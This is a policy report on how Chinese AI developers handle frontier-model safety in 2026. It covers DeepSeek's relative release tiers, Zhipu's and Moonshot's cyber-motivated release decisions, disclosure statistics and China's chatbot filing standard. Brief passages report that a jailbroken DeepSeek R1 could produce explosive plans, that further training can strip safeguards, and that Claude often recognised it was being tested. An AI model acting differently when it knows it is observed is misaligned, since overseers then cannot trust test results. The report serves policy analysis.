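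The two L1 results require nothing extra. For manipulation, DeepSeek must do a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, consider releasing the model in stages and get the committee's approval. The cyberattack result is the main obstacle to releasing the weights, which stay private unless DeepSeek can document a margin between the remaining risk and its red line.

The company could still offer Model A only through its website and API, if that channel passes a separate assessment with guardrails running. It could also retrain the model to be worse at cyberattacks. If the score fell to 75, the domain would move to L2 and the company would no longer need a documented margin.

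DeepSeek could also wait. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 95 on cyberattacks, Model A, still at 84, would fall below the frontier and drop to L2. If another Chinese developer published weights that scored 86 a few weeks later, Model A would drop to L1. DeepSeek could then release it without a red-line analysis of its cyberattack capability, even though it would give a criminal exactly the same help as when it was in L3.

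### Why DeepSeek measures itself against rivals

There is a good argument for relative tiers, which judge a release by the danger it adds. If a model that scores 86 is already available to everyone, withholding one that scores 84 protects hardly anybody. Relative tiers are also practical, because a company can run two models through the same test today, while experts may argue for years about how much help with a pathogen is too much. The tiers are strictest when DeepSeek would be the first to publish a capability, which is when its decision makes the most difference.

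DeepSeek also wants to keep publishing its models' weights. In an earlier explanation of how its models work, it described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", and it repeats that commitment in the new policy. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, allow users to keep data on their own machines, reduce dependence on any single provider and let defenders adapt models. The company says it wants to preserve these benefits while managing the risks, and it doesn't regard openness as a risk in itself.

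But every developer can make the same argument. If Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all adopted DeepSeek's tiers, each could publish anything weaker than the strongest open model after an ordinary assessment. Whenever one of them published a stronger model under L2 or L3, the threshold would rise for all of them permanently, because nobody can recall the copies. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since its risk estimates include a model's cumulative contribution. But the red-line analysis, the only check that doesn't depend on what rivals have done, starts at L2. If a rival published a model that had crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would be in L1, even if it had crossed the line too.

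The tier also depends heavily on how DeepSeek measures capabilities. It could be misleadingly low if the tests for a domain are too easy or the evaluators don't try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. A likely error in the other direction is testing American models through their public interfaces, where guardrails and refusals would lower their scores. DeepSeek's own model would then reach L3 sooner than it should, making DeepSeek more cautious.

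### A safety margin that outsiders cannot check

Under an exception to the L3 rule, DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that matches the best in the world at, for example, cyberattacks if an internal record shows a "sufficient" safety margin. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin.

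Some secrecy is reasonable. A complete account of how a model could help with a chemical weapon would be useful to people trying to build one, and the Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold such details. Expert judgement is also hard to avoid because some of the tests are so poor. But DeepSeek could let an independent evaluator read the full analysis and publish a verdict, and it hasn't promised to. It did commission Concordia AI to assess one of its V4 models in November 2026, which suggests that it isn't opposed to outside scrutiny. However, Concordia AI co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, which makes it a less independent reviewer.

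After an L3 release, outsiders would therefore have only the summary in the model card. They would learn that DeepSeek had found a safety margin and why it thought the release was justified, but they couldn't determine whether the margin was sufficient or whether another expert would agree. They could agree on the model's tier if DeepSeek names its reference models and tests.

It is too early to tell whether DeepSeek will follow the policy, which was only days old in early December. DeepSeek had not publicly held back a model under it, and so far the company has changed its procedure only on paper, without giving anything up. 刘 and 观察者网 both raise the question of what will happen when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

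### The other seven developers

No document equivalent to DeepSeek's policy was publicly known from Zhipu, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu in early December 2026. The evidence is partly indirect. METR's December 2025 count included no Chinese company, and a year later Chinese journalists compared DeepSeek's policy with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They would probably have mentioned a domestic rival's framework if they had known of one. A little-noticed document in Chinese could still exist.

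The table scores each company's published general policies. It excludes test results for individual models, and it excludes industry pledges because every signatory made the same promises.

| Developer | Risk domains | Thresholds | Evaluations | Decision rule | Nearest thing to a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes, four | Partly: relative tiers, and red lines without numbers | Yes, including tests without guardrails | Yes, with an exception at L3 | Policy summary of December 2026 |
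| Alibaba | Partly: cyberattacks | No | No | No | Compliance points, and a plan to reduce cyberattack capability |
| Tencent | Partly: cyberattacks | No | No | No | A plan to reduce cyberattack capability |
| Zhipu | No | No | No | No | A promise to publish a framework, overdue since February 2025 |
| MiniMax | No | No | No | No | The same overdue promise |
| ByteDance | No | No | No | No | The Chinese industry commitments, through Volcano Engine |
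| Baidu | No | No | No | No | The Chinese industry commitments |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | Nothing |

Alibaba and Tencent come closest to DeepSeek. According to 观察者网, both recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models to lower the risks of open release. This safeguard covers only cyberattacks, and without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell how much capability either company considers too much or what it would do if the reduction failed. Alibaba also has the compliance points that CAICT cited, but CAICT did not mention any limits on weapons or loss of control among them.

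By December 2026, Zhipu was almost 22 months late in publishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. It delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, but without a published rule, outsiders cannot predict whether it would do so again.

A company without a published framework may still have an internal one. DeepSeek's document summarizes an internal policy, and outsiders could not read even that summary before December. ByteDance or Baidu might have a similar unpublished policy. If so, publishing a summary would have little downside for them, except that outsiders could hold them to it.

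## Holding back or staging the release of model weights

A safety pledge is hardest to keep when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A developer that waits may lose users to a rival and look as if it has fallen behind, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies if they turn out to be dangerous. In 2026 two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, publicly changed a release because of what their models could do in a cyberattack.

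### Staged, restricted and hosted-only models

In a staged release, a developer opens a model in steps, for example first to a few security companies, then to paying customers, and finally to anyone who wants the weights. This improves safety only if the developer looks for problems between steps and is willing to stop. Under a permanent restriction, the developer never releases the weights publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic let only registered organisations use their models that are best at attacking software, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

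A developer may also keep a model's weights private for reasons unrelated to safety. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely explanation is commercial, since Alibaba has the servers to run a closed model and wants customers who will buy its other cloud services. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top "Max" models and asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. A safety concern about Qwen 3.6 would presumably have applied to Qwen 3.8 too, so the reversal supports Webster's explanation.

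### Zhipu's eleven-day delay

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

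Zhipu had only partly intended this result. It started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and did more post-training, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of the tasks involved finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But Zhipu writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected", above all in exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. The scores below come from the card.

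| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Best American model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and trigger them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, longer time limit | Exploit software flaws (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

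GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little because the leading models are all within a few points of each other. The models differ much more in their exploitation scores. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym, but remained far behind the best American models. Under the tiers that DeepSeek published in December, GLM-5.3 would be in L3 based on its CyberGym score but L2 based on its ExploitBench score.

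Zhipu delayed only the weights of GLM-5.3. Subscribers and API customers could use the model from the start, with safeguards against malicious requests, but Zhipu reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. The company planned to use the two-week delay to test and strengthen its controls.

Zhipu has disclosed very little about that work. *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian technology company noze, says the new information released with the weights was the licence and the benchmark methods. The methods are unusually detailed, covering time limits, software and steps to stop the model from cheating, so outsiders could try to reproduce the scores. But the model card has nothing on what the partners tested, what they found or what Zhipu changed as a result. It also repeats the CyberGym score from launch day, so readers cannot tell whether Zhipu published the original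 model or a safer one.

Zhipu was more open about the flaws its models had found. It set up a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. According to SemiAnalysis, Zhipu worked with security teams in China, and the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. Giving maintainers time to repair their software before attackers can download the tool seems a good reason for a delay. But two weeks is not long for repairs on that scale, and many maintainers are volunteers.

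Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, 11 days after launching the model and, by noze's account, three days ahead of schedule. Moonshot had also allowed 11 days between launching Kimi K3 in July and its deadline for publishing the weights. As far as Wagner knew at the time, no Chinese laboratory had ever given safety as the reason for such a gap. Zhipu kept selling access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights, so the delay cost it little. The new elements were its public explanation and its programme for security partners.

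### The licence and the Flash model

GLM-5.3's licence is almost identical to the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the software. The exception is that a company that sells access to the model or lets customers fine-tune it must pass a Zhipu security review before using it commercially if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. Zhipu decides what the review covers.

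A review could ensure that the largest cloud companies run guardrails around the model, which would protect many users. It would not stop criminals, who can download the weights without asking Zhipu. It also gives Zhipu leverage over the companies most able to undercut its own hosted service. Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought money from outside hosts, so Zhipu's clause may be as much about business as security.

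Zhipu treated GLM-5.3-Flash differently. Flash has 321 billion parameters, against 753 billion for GLM-5.3. It first appeared anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", on OpenRouter and other platforms. When Zhipu confirmed what the model was, it immediately published the weights under the plain MIT licence, while GLM-5.3's weights were still private. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times, according to noze.

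A smaller model is probably worse at cyberattacks, which would justify publishing it sooner. But Zhipu left Flash out of the benchmark table for GLM-5.3, so the table doesn't show how much worse it is. The omission matters because Flash is cheaper to run and many more people have it.

### Moonshot published first and cut back later

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments' testing institutes published their evaluation of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. It achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. However, in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20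 hours, on a company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this offensive work.

Moonshot nevertheless released the weights on time, with a restrictive licence, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot may have considered the remaining risk acceptable because K3 was far behind the leaders, but the finding about its safeguards was a good reason to wait. Waiting would have been commercially awkward, though. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Open weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot couldn't.

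Three months later, Moonshot took more care. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and practice environments. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still beat its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

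Leaving a skill out of the model, as Moonshot did, is in some ways a better safeguard than Zhipu's delay because it still applies to every downloaded copy after the weights are published. Moonshot also gave up some performance that security customers would have paid for.

But further training can restore the missing skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Zhipu more than doubled a model's ExploitBench score through post-training alone, using a base model that was already public. A group with enough computing power and expertise, such as a government, could try the same with K3.1 Pro, though most criminals probably couldn't.

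Moonshot has also said that it aims not to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. This is the closest it has come to a public threshold. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed American models, the rule would let Moonshot publish the most dangerous open model in the world as long as OpenAI or Anthropic had a stronger one limited to registered users.

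### Are open weights worth the risk?

Zhipu and Moonshot both argue that open weights help defenders. Moonshot says they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Zhipu wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". But attackers get the same weights. Zhipu's programme for security partners also shows that a developer can help defenders without releasing weights.

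That reply works only if defenders can rely on the provider. When Hugging Face was under attack, the American model it tried first refused to help. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes how Zhipu made reliable access a selling point after Anthropic's customers lost access to the company's Fable model in June, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy that runs on the user's own machines. A hospital or a small software project is also unlikely to be on a developer's list of vetted partners.

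Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open models would most hurt companies that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. This is a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against delaying releases, because most start-ups can build their product on a model that is a few months old or has had some of its hacking ability removed.

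Supporters of open release also point out that open models trail closed ones, which gives cyber defenders some months to prepare before anyone can download a capability. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), UK AISI put the gap in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepLearning.AI suggested that the alarm over GLM-5.3 might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to execute arbitrary code in the government tests. But K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with K3's 32%.

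The gap is also a poor guide to what happens once an open model can do serious damage. A closed provider can block an attacker's account or improve its guardrails, but Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified GLM-5.3. UK AISI warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning three days after GLM-5.3's launch. The argument could still be right even though OpenAI, which sells closed models, has an obvious interest in it.

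One compromise is to test first and open models according to the result. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks effectively. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* favours mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The main difficulty, raised by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is that evaluators cannot yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so they will sometimes clear a model they should have stopped, and that model will spread around the world.

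Poor measurement is a reason for more caution with weights than with hosted models. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, but if it holds a model back unnecessarily, it can still publish it a month later, after losing some users. This favours longer delays for the first open model to reach a new level of capability, as GLM-5.3 did in exploitation.

### Has anyone cancelled a release?

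As of early December 2026, no Chinese developer was publicly known to have cancelled a release on safety grounds. Webster wrote in August that companies could decide for themselves that a model was too dangerous to release openly, but he named none that had. He also observed that Beijing could have blocked the release of the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and that it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

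Developers may have cancelled models without outsiders hearing about it, since a company has little reason to announce a model it has abandoned. A developer can also keep retraining a worrying model until it is willing to publish it, as Moonshot may have done with K3.1 Pro. Zhipu has never published the thresholds it promised in Seoul, so outsiders cannot judge whether GLM-5.3 came close to them.

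## What developers publish about safety when they release a model

Most Chinese developers have published no thresholds, so outsiders have to judge a new model by what is released with it, which is usually benchmark scores for coding or mathematics and no safety results. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese releases and found that nine had a published safety result by launch day.

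### Model cards, system cards and safety results

A model card usually covers a model's purpose, benchmark scores and licence, and often appears on the download page for the weights. A system card also covers the product around the model, including the guardrails. At the leading American companies, system cards have grown into long reports, with much of the text about safety tests. Companies use the two names loosely, so a document's title doesn't reliably show what it covers.

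A model-specific safety result is a finding from a safety test of one named version of a model. A hypothetical example is "Model B 1.2 helped with 6 of 200 requests for malware." SemiAnalysis counted any concrete result for a named model on harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Reuters story. Under this broad definition, a toxicity score counted as much as a test for help with biological weapons.

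General statements about safety did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has written that it conducts "model safety assessments" and red-team testing, but in that document it doesn't name the models it tested or give any scores. Readers therefore can't use the document to compare the safety of two DeepSeek models, and outsiders have no results to try to reproduce.

### Nine results at launch

SemiAnalysis searched for public safety results on releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by the eight main developers and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. It tried to match each result to a specific release. The fullest breakdown is in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab.

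| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matched result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A matched result, timing unexplained | 6 | 0.7% |
| No matched result, but not counted as silent | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases, or 3.6%, that made headlines. The third and fourth rows come from subtraction, and press coverage of the review doesn't explain either number. The six in the third row may be results with no clear publication date. The 13 in the fourth may have had some safety information that was too vague to count, or that SemiAnalysis could not tie to one version.

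Developers that published late took a median of 42 days and at most 349. These delays matter most for open releases, because nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model.

Only four of the nine launch documents described behavioural safety, meaning how the model acts when someone asks for something harmful or tries to trick it. Three included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities, and SecurityLab reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. ПРАЙМ reports that no major Chinese developer had launched a frontier model with published tests covering all of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such tests.

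The Russian agency accused the Chinese companies in its headline of hiding the truth about their tests, but the evidence doesn't show that. SemiAnalysis measured what the companies published, and as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) points out, they could have tested in private. They also send safety documents to regulators, and an outside search could miss disclosures made only in Chinese. Beijing's binding rules don't require developers of frontier models to publish tests of dangerous capabilities.

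### Does the count include too many minor models?

One objection to SemiAnalysis's count is that not all 857 models should be expected to have their own safety reports. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, and a small variant for phones has little need for its own biological weapons test. If a developer tests only the largest model in a family and reports the result once, SemiAnalysis may count one model with a safety report and a dozen without. The sample also goes back to 2021, when American developers had barely begun to publish system cards.

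The published figures don't separate flagship models from the rest, but a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the nine companies had released ten flagships each, which is an invented number, and that every safety result belonged to a flagship, which is the assumption most favorable to the companies. Even with that assumption, only 10% of flagships would have had a safety result at launch, compared with 1.1% of all models, and 34% would have had one at any time, compared with 3.6% of all models.

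Among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, 93% have no published results, compared with 95% of all releases. SecurityLab calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap, though they do slightly better than the sample as a whole. If minor variants explained the low overall publication rate, reasoning models should have done much better, because they are newer and more capable than most of the sample.

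The objection does not affect the strictest finding, because if no frontier launch came with published tests in all three areas, the share is zero whatever the denominator.

This way of counting weakens comparisons with the United States. OpenAI and Google also release small variants, so the same method would probably put them well below 100%. A fair comparison would count both countries' models in the same way, but coverage of the review includes no such figure for American models. It also doesn't break the Chinese total down by company, so the 31 results could be three or four from each developer or nearly all from one.

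### What DeepSeek told *Nature*

The best-known Chinese safety disclosure resulted from peer review. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025 with a technical report that contained little information about safety. When the company submitted a paper on R1 to *Nature*, the referees asked for more, and the version published on 17 September 2025 included a safety report in its supplement.

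DeepSeek ran R1 through public safety benchmarks and its own set of harmful questions, compared it with rival models, tested it in about 50 languages and tried to jailbreak it. It rated R1's safety without its risk-control system as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. With the system running, the rating rose to "superior". The system checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another model for review.

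The moderate rating applies to downloaded copies of R1. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken copy could produce plans for making explosives and that further training could undermine the model's protections.

The tests mostly measured whether R1 would answer a harmful request. A threshold for biological or cyber risk requires measuring how much the answer would help a competent attacker, which the tests didn't do. The results also appeared 240 days after the launch, when DeepSeek had already released newer models. Still, the company produced a detailed and partly unflattering safety report once the referees at *Nature* asked for one. They had leverage because DeepSeek wanted the publication.

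### Two indices

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, so Chinese companies are not the only ones that disclose little.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek four points on the first 15 questions, which concern training data. DeepSeek earned two for explaining where its synthetic data came from and why the company used it, and two for describing its data processing, which includes filters for hate speech, pornography and violence. It earned none for explaining how it carries out that processing, and outsiders can't judge a filter if they know only that it exists. The omission matters more since DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which relies on filtered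 training data as a safeguard for open weights.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades companies' safety practices, whereas a transparency index rewards a company for disclosing a bad practice as much as a good one. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators from public material and a company survey. The final scores are averages of the experts' grades. The table also includes the highest-ranked company, Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI.

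| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) |

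Zhipu fell from a D in the previous edition and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks, and Zhipu and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI in that area. All three failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. This fits the SemiAnalysis finding, but the grades and that finding both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results does badly in each.

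The index's indicators include answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The gap of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before GLM-5.3's delay, Moonshot's removal of cyber data and DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek got an F for safety frameworks because it did not have one then. It has since written one, but published it only briefly. The index does not grade Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu.

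The top four companies in the ranking are American, but nationality explains less than that suggests. xAI, also American, scored below China's Zhipu and Alibaba, and France's Mistral came last. In an interview for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, declined to speculate on whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been working the longest.

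In their written comments, the reviewers attributed the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". They described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" when it comes to highly advanced AI. If they are right, the companies do little beyond what regulators require, so the lack of a publication rule is important.

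### GLM-5.3 beside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 is among the best Chinese documents for a comparison, given how SemiAnalysis rated it. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eleven months earlier, so Zhipu had time to learn from it. The rows below are based partly on the criteria for such documents in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

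| Item | GLM-5.3 model card | Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Mainly cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons (including biological), autonomous AI research, deception and sabotage |
| Cyber results | Scores on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Scores on CyberGym and other tests |
| Cyber test methods | Time limits, software, steps against cheating | Described test by test |
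| Link to a safety framework | None, as Zhipu has not published one | Released under the third level of Anthropic's safety policy |
| Cyber threshold | None | No formal one |
| Outside testers | Security partners, with no findings | Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, with findings |
| Effect of safety work before release | Not stated | Discussed, with comparisons to earlier models |

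The two documents are similar on cyberattacks. Both report scores that outsiders can try to reproduce, and neither company had a formal threshold that a high score would cross. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic assessed cyber risk continuously but had no threshold for it at any level of its policy.

The documents differ far more on risks other than hacking. Anthropic's card shows what else the company tested for and which level of safeguards it chose as a result. Zhipu's card leaves most of this unclear, even though Zhipu had the stronger reason to test widely before release because it published the weights.

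Anthropic also reported that Claude often recognised it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. The closest thing to such an awkward finding in Zhipu's card is the admission that cyber capability grew faster than the company expected. That admission is partly an advertisement, because Zhipu sells its model to programmers and security teams.

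## What is filed with regulators or disclosed only in Chinese

If an English-language search finds no safety results from a Chinese developer, the developer may never have tested its model, may have kept the results private, or may have disclosed them in a Chinese report or share prospectus that foreign safety researchers don't read. Some private testing certainly happens in China, because a company has to give regulators a safety assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

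### How a company files a chatbot

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. It applies to services for the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The wording is vague, but in practice it covers public chatbots and image generators, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year.

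The company must also register its algorithm, a separate procedure required by older rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Under the deepfake rules, both the company that offers the service and the one that supplies the technology must register, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation.

The company must then complete the security assessment required by Article 17 of the Interim Measures. SESEC notes that a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the standard for it. That document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lets the company do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. The company marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If it does the assessment itself, the report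 is signed by its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part. A company that does not meet some provisions can still submit a report if it gives reasons and a plan for meeting them later.

According to Concordia AI, regulators get access to the model before launch and check its performance themselves, so they do not have to rely on the report alone. Both the provincial office and the national CAC must approve the filing, which is why Concordia AI compares the process to licensing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed instead registers with the local office, a lighter procedure.

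Services that file successfully go on a public list. The figures below come from Concordia AI for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025, and the latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2024 figure for apps was calculated by subtraction.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
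|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Apps must also show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, so anyone can check whether a Chinese chatbot has cleared the process. But the notices contain no scores or assessment reports, and they include only completed filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies failed or had to try again. The notices also contain little information about individual model versions. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, although the big developers update their models every few months.

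### What the test contains

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, incorporates most of TC260's document and came into force on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so a company that wants approval can hardly ignore it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it.

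Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three. The minimums in the last column follow from those numbers.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
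| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Any of the above, as the company chooses | | 870 |

The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from this bank and checks that at least 90% of the model's answers contain none of the 31 risks. It also needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions sampled from each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and at most 5% of the second. For the training data, at least 96% must pass when people check a sample of 4,000 items, and at least 98% when software checks a tenth of the total.

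The standard requires less political content in the main question bank than its reputation suggests. Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The bank must include at least 150 questions on these three, or 7.5% of the smallest permitted bank. The rest of the group includes terrorism, pornography and false information, and discrimination is guaranteed more questions than the whole group. But a company worried about its licence can also use the 870 questions not assigned to any risk for politics.

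Politics is more prominent in the bank of questions that a model should answer, where nine of the thirteen listed topics are about China, including its political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses every question about the Communist Party would therefore fail, so a developer has to train it to give acceptable answers. This is harder than training it to refuse, and probably takes up a good deal of the safety team's time.

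Companies are not required to include any questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A company could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or harm to people's health, but it does not have to. The cybersecurity provisions cover attacks on the service, such as backdoors hidden in the model or malicious inputs, but not attacks that a user might carry out with the model's help.

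The 2024 document had one sentence on such dangers. It told companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document attached no test, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out in a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that a May 2024 draft had already dropped it. Ng also thought regulators could add frontier risks to the self-assessment if they became worried enough. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final national standards dealt with current harms instead of emerging frontier risks.

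Adding a few questions wouldn't be enough, because the pass rate covers all the risks together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a developer's bank were about biological weapons, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The model could give dangerous answers to all 25 and still score 97.5% if it answered the rest properly. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, which each do little harm, but a test for weapons needs its own threshold. Like DeepSeek's tests of R1, the existing test also doesn't measure how much an answer would help an attacker.

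### What open weights escape

The filing duty applies to services, so a developer that only uploads weights to a site such as Hugging Face, without offering a chatbot in China, appears to have nothing to file. Webster describes China's rules as unusually well developed for models hosted in the country, especially on censorship and monitoring, but those measures do not carry over to downloaded weights. The standard requires providers to screen users' inputs, suspend people who keep asking for illegal content, employ staff to monitor the service and handle complaints.

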